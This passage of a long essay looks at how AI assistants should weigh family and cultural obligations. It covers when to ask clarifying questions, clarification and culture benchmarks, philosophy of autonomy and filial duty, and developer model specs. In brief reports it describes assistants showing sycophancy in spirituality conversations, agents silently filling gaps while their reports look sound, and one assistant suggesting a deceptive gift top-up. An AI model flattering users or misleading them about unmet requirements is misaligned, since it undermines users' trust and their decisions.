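Let *p* be the chance that the uncle has a recognised say in the decision. If he does, a blunt message damages the relationship, which we count as a loss of 10. If he doesn't, a deferential message is a loss of 2, because the user sounds as if they are asking permission and may have to write again. Asking the user first is a loss of 1 in time and annoyance, and we assume for now that the answer settles the matter. The expected losses are then 10*p* for the blunt message, 2(1 − *p*) for the deferential one, and 1 for asking.

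| Chance that the uncle has a say | Blunt message | Deferential message | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.5** | 1.9 | 1 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.4 | **1** |
| 70% | 7 | **0.6** | 1 |

Asking is better than sending the blunt message when 10*p* is more than 1, or *p* is above 0.1. It is better than sending the deferential message when 2(1 − *p*) is more than 1, or *p* is below 0.5. So the assistant should ask when the chance that the uncle has a say is between 10% and 50%. This range is centred below 50% because being wrongly blunt is a worse mistake than being wrongly deferential. If the uncle probably has a say, the assistant can write respectfully without checking.

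A cue matters only if it moves the assistant's estimate out of the range where asking is best. If the assistant starts at 20% and the name Kwame raises its estimate to 30%, asking is still the best choice, so the name doesn't change what the assistant should do. If the user writes "he raised me, and we don't do anything without him", the estimate might jump to 90%, and the assistant no longer needs to ask.

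A question should also help the assistant choose between messages. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) says that a question has no positive information value if no answer would change the assistant's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its options. The assistant could learn a good deal by asking for the user's ethnic group and still be left with a chance between 10% and 50%. Asking "Would he expect you to ask him first, or just to tell him?" is much more likely to settle which message to write.

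Users' answers are often less decisive than the calculation assumes. If one user in four replies "it's complicated" and leaves the assistant's estimate at 30%, the assistant must fall back on the deferential message in those cases. The expected loss from asking then rises from 1 to 1.35, barely below the 1.4 from writing that message straight away.

Asking is best over a wider range of chances if the assistant will send the message itself, because the user can no longer catch a mistake before the uncle reads it. If this makes both mistakes three times as bad, at 30 and 6, asking is best for any chance between about 3% and 83%. But questions may also become more of a burden, for example if the user has left the agent to work overnight. If that burden triples too, the range returns to 10% to 50%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that compete for one person's attention,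 and notes that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Waiting then delays less of the work, although the message to the uncle still has to wait.

A drafting assistant can also write two messages and label each with its assumption: "If your uncle expects to be consulted, use the first. If he only needs to know, use the second." Suppose the effort of reading both counts as 0.5. One user in ten might still send the wrong one, which adds 0.44 when the chance is 30%, for a total of 0.94, slightly better than asking. The user also doesn't have to describe the family's rules, which helps because people can often recognise the right message more easily than they can explain why it is right. An agent that sends the message itself can't do this without going back to the user, because it can only send one.

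### Do assistants ask when something is missing?

Models rarely ask for clarification, even when they can tell that a request is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Some were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5% of ambiguous cases.

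The models may have been worse at recognising ambiguity than those figures suggest, because many also labelled clear questions ambiguous. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask. This is worrying for requests about families, where a model may have plenty of information about Akan inheritance but none about the particular uncle a user mentions.

Newer systems have a similar problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed important details from nearly 900 research questions and gave them to three AI research agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4. The agents usually failed to detect that anything was missing. Their reports met fewer of the original requirements, but the citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little sign of the problem. The agents' searches also drew less on the user's words and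 apparently more on what the models had learned in training. The default profile fills gaps in family requests in much the same way.

When the agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the problem. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, because agents may notice a gap mainly when the question is especially unclear. But the result does suggest that a note such as "I've assumed your uncle expects to be consulted" won't fix a single wrong draft. Offering two drafts should work better, because one of them should fit.

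An assistant can also ask too many questions. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long agent tasks, an AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

Training can improve the questions an assistant asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a method that starts with a complete request, removes some of its details and rewards a model for asking questions that help it recover what the user wanted. Models trained this way with simulated users also did better with real people. A developer could apply the method to families by describing a full household situation and hiding the uncle's role. But the model would learn to ask only about the kinds of obligation the developer thought to include.

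### Working out hidden constraints over several turns

In a longer conversation, an assistant may learn about the family without asking, because users mention details as they go. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in simulated conversations of this kind. The scenarios cover 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian societies, with topics including duties to parents, courtship, gifts and weddings.

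GPT-5 mini plays the user, who reveals the situation gradually. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father wants help negotiating with a hotel over a wedding tea ceremony, but he doesn't mention until his third message that he will bring incense. The assistant receives only the chat, not the list of success criteria, taboos and unsafe suggestions that GPT-5 mini then uses to judge the conversation.

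Each model completed 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a local language. The models' scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness averaged 3.73 out of 5, ranging from 3.25 for Mistral Small to 4.28 for GPT-5 mini. On average, the models avoided every listed taboo and unsafe suggestion in 81.2% of conversations. GPT-5.4 did best at 91.0%, and Mistral Small did worst at 68.4%.

Those percentages include failures other than cultural mistakes. In one failed conversation, an Indonesian uncle with a small pension worried that his gift at a nephew's wedding would look stingy. The assistant suggested a reasonable sum, but added that a relative could secretly top it up so that the public total looked larger. The judge counted this as deception, although some families might consider it a kindness.

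Another failure involved a woman in Malaysian Borneo whose neighbour had brought *tuak*, a rice wine, to a dinner. She had little money and asked whether to return the favour with a small jar of tuak or a simple lunch. The assistant recommended the tuak, and the judge gave it the lowest score for harmlessness because it hadn't checked whether alcohol was acceptable to Muslim neighbours. That seems harsh, since someone who brings tuak to dinner probably doesn't object to it. But the user later asked for a note that would suit "mixed neighbours", which should have prompted the assistant to ask who else would be there.

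Differences between groups were small. GPT-5 mini's average score varied by 0.165 points across identities and was lower for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia. The gap between the best and worst models was about six times as large. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in local languages than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower in local languages.

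GPT-5 mini came first, but it also played the user and judged the conversations, which is a reason for caution. Tan and colleagues had 42 people from matching regions rate 1,250 conversations. GPT-5 mini's scores were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people agreed that closely 87.5% of the time. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, because a judge who always gave a 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. The raters also saw only conversations in which the assistant had been told the hidden facts, so they didn't check the judge's scores for conversations in which the assistant had to guess.

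GPT-5 mini avoided taboos and unsafe suggestions in 87.7% of conversations, and giving it those hidden facts raised that rate by 5.5 percentage points. The increase shows roughly how much good questions could help in this test. Even if the assistant learned everything relevant, it would still fail in about 7% of conversations, compared with 12% when it had to guess.

The researchers took the taboos from a list of 962 entries and matched them to scenarios by region and type. An assistant can therefore do well on the test by following a group's documented customs. The test is a much weaker measure of how the assistant would treat a family that had dropped those customs.

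### How psychiatrists ask about culture

Psychiatrists face a similar choice between presuming and asking. Bäärnhielm, Rohlof and DeMarinis (2024) warn in *Clinical implementation of the DSM-5 cultural formulation interview* that clinicians who don't assess cultural factors properly may misdiagnose patients or misjudge how ill they are. Patients may also lose trust and withhold important information.

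The Cultural Formulation Interview, which the American Psychiatric Association added to its diagnostic manual in 2013, asks patients how they understand their problem, what they think caused it, who supports them and what help they want. According to *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*, the interview has 16 core questions, 12 extra modules and a version for people close to the patient. That version gives the clinician a second account of the family, which an assistant seldom gets.

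An international field trial tested an earlier 14-question version with 75 clinicians and 318 patients at 11 sites in six countries. Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar (2026), in *Culture hidden in plain sight*, report that this version was feasible, acceptable and useful overall. Clinicians rated it lower than patients did, partly because it took time and some questions were difficult.

Deshmukh and colleagues also reviewed what 128 clinicians in nine countries had reported about using the interview, in the field trial and in later studies. The complaints about time persisted, as did discomfort with questions about cultural identity. The interview helped clinicians build rapport and understand patients' lives, but it contributed inconsistently to diagnosis and treatment. Patients talked about family obligations and money worries, but many clinicians either didn't recognise these as cultural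 or didn't know what to do with them.

Similarly, the models that Miao and colleagues tested could identify a user's country but often failed to answer in the units used there. Asking a good question won't help much if the assistant doesn't use the answer when it writes the message.

### Can questions tire or stereotype people?

A full cultural interview is too much to ask of someone who wants a text message. *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance* describes a trial in which clinicians set aside about an hour for sessions using the questions. A patient starting months of treatment may accept that, but the user with the uncle may be in a hurry.

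The calculation can account for this. If the penalty for asking a question is 1.5 instead of 1, asking is best only when the chance that the uncle has a say is between 15% and 25%. If the penalty is above about 1.67, asking is never best. A second question may well annoy the user more than the first, so an assistant should rarely ask more than one before offering a draft.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task seldom asked about ambiguous wording, which speakers often seemed to have left vague to save time. But those people could see the task in front of them, whereas an assistant can't see the family. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask when even their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if they knew more. By that standard, an assistant needn't ask how to sign off a birthday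 message, but it should ask before it cancels the transfers that pay for a grandmother's medicine.

The objection about stereotyping is harder to answer. If an assistant asks Kwame but not Mark, "Does your uncle need to approve this?", it has already drawn a conclusion from the name, even if the question sounds neutral. Kwame may reasonably conclude that the assistant thinks he needs permission. Questions about background, such as "What is the custom in your culture?", make the problem worse because they treat the user as a spokesman for a whole people. Clinicians were uneasy about this sort of question, and several of the studies in Deshmukh and colleagues' review recommend making the identity questions less abstract.

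An assistant can avoid much of the problem by responding to what the user wrote instead of the user's name. Both men wrote that an uncle says they "can't" take a job, and that word is reason enough to ask either of them whether the uncle expects to be consulted. Researchers could test whether the name affects the assistant's response by changing only the name and checking whether the assistant still asks.

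Treating the two alike leaves Mark worse off if their chances really differ. Suppose the chance that the uncle has a say is 30% for Kwame and 5% for Mark. On the earlier numbers, Mark loses 1 point if the assistant asks and 0.5 on average if it writes a blunt message, so an unnecessary question leaves him half a point worse off. That loss is small, and the 5% is itself a guess from Mark's name, since his uncle may have raised him.

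## How much weight should a family's norms carry once they are known?

Suppose the assistant asks the user in Ghana whether the uncle expects to be consulted, and the user replies, "Yes. He paid my fees, and in our family he has the final say on things like this." The assistant now knows the norm but must still choose between a message that asks permission and one that announces a departure. Philosophers have long argued about how much authority a group's norms should have over its members, and four of their positions would lead to different messages.

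| Position | What the assistant would do about the uncle |
|---|---|
| Follow the community's norms | Draft a request for his consent, and warn that leaving without it would be wrong |
| Put independent choice first | Draft the announcement the user asked for |
| Respect relational autonomy | Find out what the user wants from him and whether they can safely disagree, then draft accordingly |
| Hold a floor of rights and allow latitude above it | Draft either message, but object if he threatens violence or takes the user's passport |

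### Should the community's norms decide?

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), a classic defence of community norms, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that what is just in a society depends on the meanings its members share. The uncle's claim makes sense on this view. In some families, adults pay for children who aren't their own and expect a say in those children's lives later. An outsider who approves of the school fees but dismisses the expectation of a say has misunderstood the arrangement. Language models have particular reason to be cautious here because they are poor at judging how societies differ.

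Another political philosopher, Susan Moller Okin, objected to Walzer in 1989 by asking whose understandings count as the shared ones. She developed the objection in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), an essay about governments that grant special rights to minority groups. Many of the customs that groups guard most closely concern marriage, sex, children and inheritance. They operate mainly at home and usually restrict women and girls more than men. A group's spokespeople are mostly older men, and some older women support them because the same rules have given these women standing. A government that asks a group about its customs therefore tends to hear from those who benefit, and it may end up helping them control everyone else.

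Okin gives the example of France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in several wives. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, they said polygamy had been barely tolerable in the African countries they came from and was unbearable in France, where several wives might share one small flat.

The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin judged Islam from outside and overlooked Muslim women who argue for equality from religious texts. The political theorist Bonnie Honig added that veiling can mean different things to the women who veil, and that Western societies have their own ways of controlling women. These criticisms of how Okin described other cultures are fair, but they don't answer the point about who speaks for a group. The reformers al-Hibri mentions support that point, because they disagree with the men who usually speak for the group.

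Chandran Kukathas argued that groups may live by their own rules as long as members can leave. Okin answered in 2002 that many girls can't realistically leave, because their families may end their schooling early or marry them young, and they could lose everyone they love by leaving. The freedom to leave also does little for someone who wants to stay in the family and still take the job.

Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of minority rights, largely agreed with Okin. He argues that liberals can support protecting a group from pressure by the wider society, but generally can't support helping it restrict its own members. Likewise, an assistant can refrain from lecturing a family about its customs without helping relatives impose them on a member who objects.

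Okin was writing about governments. An assistant can't grant anyone rights, and it may be talking to the niece instead of the elders. But when a user writes "in our culture the uncle decides", the weight that norm should carry still depends a great deal on whether the user is the uncle.

### Should the user's own choice come first?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults usually know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives turn out. He also thought that people who do things only because they are the custom never exercise their ability to choose. An assistant has a further reason to put the user's choice first, which is that it can't check an absent uncle's authority. If it wrongly defers to him, it takes a decision away from the person it is supposed to help.

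Family decisions rarely affect only one person. Mill accepted this, and thought a man who squanders the money he needs to support his family deserves blame for breaking a duty to them. Anyone who puts free choice first therefore needs to say which duties limit it, and these duties differ between kinship systems. Most would include feeding one's children, and an Akan lineage might add paying for a cousin's schooling.

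Putting the user's choice first settles who decides but leaves open what they should decide. The assistant can describe the debt to the uncle, and the user can choose to honour it. This is a better reply than counting only the duties people have taken on voluntarily, for example by making a promise or having a child. The user was a child when the uncle paid the fees and couldn't have agreed to repay him, but many people in that position would still feel they owed him something. Leaving the choice to the user seems right to me for a competent adult who is free to refuse, but some users aren't.

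### Governing one's life with other people

*Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, uses its title as a label for a group of views about how relationships affect people's ability to run their own lives. People learn to make decisions from those who raise them, and they keep the ability partly because others take them seriously. Someone who relies on an uncle's advice may therefore be fully autonomous, while a relative who ridicules their every opinion can make them less autonomous without giving any orders.

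Supporters of relational autonomy disagree about how much it requires. On procedural accounts, a decision is a person's own if they reached it through adequate reflection, whatever they decided. Substantive accounts add further conditions, such as self-respect or real alternatives. Stoljar has argued that choices based on oppressive ideas about women can fail to be autonomous even when the woman has reflected on them.

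Critics can object that the procedural version may validate the choices of somebody who has thoroughly learned subordination, and that the substantive version may imply that a devout woman's decisions aren't really hers. An assistant would also have to make this judgement from a few paragraphs of text. The philosopher Andrea Westlund instead looks at whether people are ready to answer for their commitments when someone questions them, however traditional their reasons are.

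The assistant could reasonably look for such reasons in conversation, for example by asking, "What would you like him to understand about the move?" This works only if the assistant is willing to question people. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality, the highest rate for any topic. An assistant may therefore simply agree with a user who mentions a religious duty.

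### When is acceptance of a duty someone's own view?

A person may accept a duty because they never had a realistic chance of refusing it. Philosophers call such attitudes adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its name from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, a labourer in the Indian state of Kerala who carried bricks for years while men earned more for lighter work and had chances of promotion that women didn't. Her husband spent most of his wages on himself, so hers supported the family. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum argues that if contentment proved an arrangement was fair, the people with the lowest expectations would have no claim to anything better. She therefore judges arrangements by what people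 are able to do and be, using a list of ten basic capabilities that includes bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

Outsiders can easily take this too far. Uma Narayan wrote about secluded, veiled women in Old Delhi who complained about the heat and the limits on their movement and schooling, but valued the respectability that veiling gave them. They understood their situation and were making the best bargain they could.

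Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences as those that conflict with a person's basic wellbeing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. Khader denies that these preferences generally show a lack of autonomy, since a sensible person with poor options may well choose one of them. Khader's remedy is to improve the person's options, in discussion with them.

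A woman might hand her whole salary to her husband's elder brother, who runs the household, and ask an assistant to help her live on the allowance he gives her. If she eats well, gets free childcare and could keep some of her pay if she asked, the assistant has little reason to doubt that she accepts the arrangement. It should give her acceptance much less weight if she is skipping insulin to stay within the allowance. The assistant should help with the budget in either case, but in the second it should also discuss how she could get insulin without waiting for the brother's approval.

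Independence can be an adaptive preference too. A man who says he never wanted to live near his relatives may have reached that view after finding he couldn't afford a home in their city. An assistant that looks for adaptive preferences only in dutiful users applies a double standard.

### A floor of rights, with latitude above it

A floor of rights would guarantee everyone certain protections, such as freedom from violence and the freedom to refuse a marriage, and leave other arrangements to families. Its main advantage is that people can agree on the protections without agreeing on why they matter. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, can both reject wife-beating for different reasons. The floor is also easier for an assistant to apply, because the assistant only has to check for a few serious dangers, not judge a whole way of life.

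The best-known objection is that the floor comes from one culture. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations that a declaration of human rights might express only Western values. But people from many countries helped draft the declaration. Shaista Ikramullah, a delegate from Pakistan, supported its article on equal rights in marriage partly as a protection against child marriage. Disagreement has persisted, and many of the governments that joined the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women refused to be bound by parts of its article on marriage and family life. But those refusals are weak evidence of what women in those countries want, for the reason Okin gave.

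A more practical problem is that any plausible floor leaves most family requests undecided. No human right determines whether the user should phone the uncle before accepting the job. An assistant therefore needs another position for ordinary cases, and relational autonomy fits best because it gives weight to family ties but lets adults make their own decisions.

On this combined view, the uncle's norm matters as evidence of how he will react, and it matters more if the user accepts it, but it doesn't give the uncle a veto. Relatives' interests count separately from the norms, since the grandmother needs her medicine whether or not custom makes the user responsible for paying for it.

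### Is advice biased if it differs from the local average?

A difference between an assistant's advice and the average opinion in the user's country is weak evidence of bias, even if the survey data are accurate, because the people who ask for advice aren't a random sample of that country's population. Researchers sometimes treat any such difference as bias, as the ten-country audit did.

Suppose 80 of every 100 people in a town accept that an uncle may veto a job abroad, and 20 don't. Suppose also that 5% of those who accept the rule ask an assistant about such a veto, and 25% of those who reject it do. Then five of the nine people asking reject the rule, although most of the town accepts it. People who accept the rule could instead be more likely to ask, if they worry more about breaking it. In either case, the town's average is a poor guide to what the person asking believes.

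Popular norms can also be harmful, and advice that follows them can be appalling. In household surveys in some countries, most women have agreed that a husband is justified in hitting his wife for at least one of several listed reasons, such as going out without telling him.

The local average still helps predict consequences. If nearly everyone in the town thinks the uncle has a veto, a user who ignores him may face criticism from people they have never discussed the job with, and the assistant should mention this. A better test of bias would keep the family's situation the same and change only whether the user wants to accept the uncle's decision or overrule him. If the assistant readily helps with one choice but keeps questioning the other, it is biased, whatever the local average is.

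### Is advice centred on autonomy neutral?

An assistant that tells every user the decision is theirs still takes a position on family norms, even though it leaves the user free to choose any way of life. By asking "What do you want?", it treats the job as one person's decision, which is exactly what the uncle disputes. If the user came to ask "What do I owe him?", the assistant has also replaced their question with a different one.

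The options an assistant lists can also bias its advice. For a family quarrel, it might suggest setting boundaries or seeing a therapist but leave out asking the user's mother to speak to her brother, which would be the obvious first step in many families.

Political philosophers distinguish between neutral reasons for a policy and neutral effects. A government might protect free choice without favouring any way of life, and some traditions might still decline as a result. Autonomy-centred advice is unlikely to be neutral in its effects, and developers don't always offer neutral reasons for it either. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company wants models to follow instructions from developers and users partly "because we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". It adds that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view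 of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

I think an assistant should generally leave adults' decisions to them, but autonomy needs justifying like any other value. This is more important for AI because a model that always recommends independence could influence millions of families, while a friend with the same habit affects only a few.

### Could models negotiate a compromise?

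If neither the local average nor the user's autonomy is a neutral standard, perhaps models could find a fair midpoint between cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, tried to compute one. They trained eight models on about 150,000 questions and answers generated from World Values Survey data, so that each model expressed the values of one country, such as Iraq, Denmark or the United States. Two models then negotiated over a disputed question by proposing guidelines and giving a reason for each.

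A program scored every proposal on how close it stayed to the model's opening position, how close it came to the other side's guidelines, and how much it differed from the model's own earlier proposals, with these criteria weighted 5:5:2. The negotiation ended when neither side could improve its score by adding a guideline. This produced a set of weighted guidelines for each side, which the program turned into a written statement.

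In the researchers' example, models representing an English-speaking and an African-Islamic culture converged on "Respect Sovereignty", with weights of 0.62 and 0.61. Human rights remained among the values but were secondary. After further training on negotiated answers, the two sides moved closer together and both became more traditional.

The method did better than an ordinary debate between models, which tended to drift towards the American position. This is evidence that such debates may favour Western values. But the program measured agreement by comparing texts, so the result doesn't show that people in either country would accept the compromise. A vague principle might also score well because each side can interpret it in its own way.

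The negotiation also treats each country as a single party. The training data includes minority answers in proportion to their share of the survey, but an Iraqi woman who disagrees with the majority isn't represented separately in the negotiation. Applied to families, "respect sovereignty" would probably mean letting each household run its own affairs, which is the kind of deference Okin warned about. The method also handles only two parties, while the example of the job abroad involves the user, the uncle, the mother and the grandmother.

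### What the developers' current rules require

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The result resembles a minimum set of rights with latitude beyond it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

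OpenAI wants models to strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", in the words of Newsroom America. Other parts of the revision sound less individualist. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, models should encourage users' involvement with the people around them where this fits the users' goals, and should avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. For example, a user who wants a respectful letter to an uncle shouldn't have to read a paragraph about boundaries first.

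OpenAI treats unstated intentions as something to explore with the user. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it says a user might realise that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments", and that the model can help them think about it. OpenAI doesn't specify those commitments. One person's might be to their family, and another's to a career they gave up for their family.

In an example in the revised Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 explains that the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than ordering straight away or refusing. The same approach would suit a user who once wrote "don't let me lend my brother money again" and now wants to send him some. It would suit a rule the uncle made less well, because the user never asked the assistant to enforce it.

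OpenAI's rules on third parties depend on social norms. 日本時事新聞 reports that models should consider the people affected by their work, and that they need "explicit and specific permission" from the user for any side effect that would harm others more than social convention allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the transfers that pay for a grandmother's medicine. The user's lineage would probably see this as a serious breach, while a family that expects the state to pay for medicine might not. So whether the agent needs permission could depend on whose conventions it applies.

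The Spec's privacy rules protect users from relatives as well as strangers. In KIberblick's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A draft to her mother-in-law raises the same issue, even if the mother-in-law believes she has a right to know. The company also wants users never to have to wonder whether personalisation made an answer worse, as a Ghanaian might well do after mentioning Ghana and getting a deferential draft.

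OpenAI notes that its five values don't cover everything people care about, and users can ask for a particular perspective. Someone could request the advice a traditional Akan elder would give, but the model shouldn't adopt that perspective merely to please the user.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to lean towards autonomy when an adult wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people on their own terms, to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and to look for fair ways for people with deep differences to live together. Claude should be considerate to third parties but needn't represent their interests. In a negotiation, for example, it can be honest with the other side while working for the user. It is harder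 to treat an uncle as the other side, because the user may want him to be satisfied with the outcome too.

Checking whether a model follows such principles is difficult. Anthropic says that honesty and respect for autonomy are subtler than sycophancy, and that it has begun to monitor them in the reports it publishes with new models. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The transfer to the cousin would be a harder example, because one relative could call it a gift that the user may stop at any time and another could call it a debt to the lineage. Neither company's rules settle which relative is right.

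## What should an assistant assume about duties to parents?

Suppose a user writes, "Write to my brother, who sends nothing home for our mother." The user clearly thinks the brother is failing in a duty. Whether he is failing depends on what the mother needs, what he can afford, who else is helping and how she treated him. It also depends on why grown children owe their parents anything, which philosophers disagree about.

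### Why would a grown child owe anything?

Children don't choose their parents, and parents have to feed and clothe them, so it isn't obvious that children owe their parents anything in return. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* sets out the main attempts to explain why they might.

On the debt account, children must repay what their parents spent on raising them, regardless of what the parents need or the children can afford, unless the parents release them. If billionaires pay $200,000 for their daughter's education, she owes them for it even though they don't need the money. Few philosophers defend this version, but many relatives talk this way when they bring up school fees.

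On the gratitude account, whether parents are owed thanks depends on why they acted. A son owes thanks to a mother who tried to help him and failed, but not to a father who paid for an elite school only to keep up the family's reputation. The philosopher Fred Berger thought a warm handshake at the age of independence would be too little, but also that gratitude can't require people to give up control of their own lives. Brynn Welch objects that this gives people too little guidance, because a daughter can be grateful and still not know whether to send flowers or pay for a nursing home.

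Jane English (1992) argues in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* that they owe "nothing". She thinks children ought to do a great deal for their parents, but out of love, as friends do, and not as repayment. These duties depend on both sides' needs and means, and they end if the relationship does. Simon Keller replied that drifting apart is no excuse for neglecting good parents. Manyul (2014), in *New Issue of Dao, and Article Discussion*, doubts that everyone shares Keller's intuition, because that excuse seems to lie behind much of what families do outside Confucian societies.

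In Keller's own account, the duty is to provide "special goods", which parents can get from almost nobody but their children, or children from almost nobody but their parents. A child should provide such a good if the parent needs it, the parent has provided special goods too, and the child is able to. Regular visits are one example. Nursing care is a special good only where the state and other providers don't supply it, so a son in one country could owe his parents phone calls while a son in another could owe them monthly payments.

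Keller also thinks that children may owe less to parents who unreasonably disown them, because filial duties belong to a reciprocal relationship. Welch replies that a mother with dementia can't give anything back either, but that her daughter still has duties to her. Welch therefore bases filial duties on both special goods and gratitude, so that what the parent deserves also counts.

Welch's version can be more demanding, because it may require children to put themselves in a position to help, for example by taking a better-paid job. Under this version, the eldest child in the ten-country audit, who had to choose between a career abroad and a struggling family, might have a duty to go abroad. Keller denies that filial duty can dictate a career.

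A Confucian account starts from *xiao*, usually translated "filial piety". *How Remonstration Fails* (Sarkissian, 2023) argues that the classical texts mostly require it whether or not the parents deserve it. Their model is the legendary emperor Shun, whose family tried to kill him twice, once by setting fire to a building while he was on the roof and once by burying him in a well. Shun went on serving his parents and wept because they didn't love him. In several texts, children may gently correct a parent but should give way if the parent won't listen.

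Other Confucians disagree. The ancient philosopher Xunzi told sons to follow what is right rather than their fathers, though Sarkissian thinks Xunzi had little influence on the later tradition. The modern scholar Tu Weiming says in Philosophy Now that obeying an abusive father goes against basic Confucian principles. A user who writes "we're a Confucian family" could therefore hold either view.

These accounts have different implications for children of neglectful parents and for eldest children.

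| Account | If the parents neglected the child | If the child is the eldest |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | The child has little to repay, unless the parents spent heavily without caring much | Owes more only if the parents spent more on them |
| Gratitude | The child owes nothing for benefits given without goodwill | Owes no more than the others, and may deserve their thanks for helping to raise them |
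| Friendship | The child owes nothing unless the two now have a loving relationship | May owe less than a younger child who is closer to the parents |
| Special goods | The child owes nothing if the parents never provided such goods | Owes more only if better able to provide what the parents need |
| Confucian, as Sarkissian reads the classics | The child still owes care and respect | Ranks above younger siblings, and an eldest son traditionally leads the rites for the ancestors |

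Four of the five accounts give an eldest child no extra duty simply for being born first. But a family may have asked more of its eldest for years, and the younger children may have planned accordingly. The accounts mainly address what one child owes a parent, so they give little guidance on how siblings should divide the work. Hunt's *What grounds special treatment between siblings?* adapts the gratitude, friendship and special goods accounts to siblings and finds that each fails to explain some common intuitions about what siblings should do for one another.

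### Affection and authority

Psychologists once disagreed about whether filial piety was good or bad for people. Some found that it went with warmth and close families, others that it went with harsh parenting and less independence. Bedford and Yeh (2019), in *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, argue that the two camps were measuring different things. Their dual model separates two kinds:

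- Reciprocal filial piety grows out of affection and gratitude. A daughter phones her father because she enjoys talking to him and wants to know how he is.
- Authoritarian filial piety comes from a child's place in the family hierarchy. A daughter sets aside her own wishes because her father is her father, and because the family's name and line matter.

A person can be high on both kinds, high on one or low on both. People high on both tend to find ways to combine their parents' needs with their own. People high only on the authoritarian kind often experience what they do for their parents as self-sacrifice.

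The two kinds of filial piety also have different links with mental health. *The Relationship Between Dual Filial Piety and Mental Disorders and Symptoms* (Han and Cheung, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of Chinese and Korean adolescents and young adults. Those with more reciprocal filial piety tended to be less depressed (a correlation of -0.20) and less anxious (-0.11). Authoritarian filial piety had no clear link with either. It was associated with a lower risk of suicide in one study of rural Chinese youth, but in interviews with patients with eating disorders, it seemed to add to the pressure on them.

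These links are weak. A correlation of -0.20 means that reciprocal filial piety accounts for about 4% of the variation in depression. Most of the studies also measured everything at a single point in time, so they can't show that filial piety protects anyone. Kind parents could make their children both more affectionate and less depressed.

The evidence doesn't show that deference is harmful. *Filial Piety Across Sociocultural Context and the Life Span* (Kyeong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study in which authoritarian filial piety was associated with lower life satisfaction. But *The association between dual filial piety and life satisfaction* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2025) combines 21 studies with 11,775 participants and finds that both authoritarian and reciprocal filial piety were associated with higher satisfaction. An assistant that treated every deferential user as a victim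 would go well beyond these results.

Children's reasons for caring for ageing parents seem to affect how both fare. Bedford and Yeh describe a study of end-of-life care in which reciprocal filial piety was associated with less strain on the children and more self-worth in the parents. Care based on authority was associated with neither benefit. In the 1980s, China introduced voluntary contracts in which children promised to support their parents, and a later study found that these contracts eroded affection and led to more lawsuits within families. Research on older Singaporeans, cited by Kyeong and colleagues, suggests that help with housework can make parents feel worse if it takes away their sense of control.

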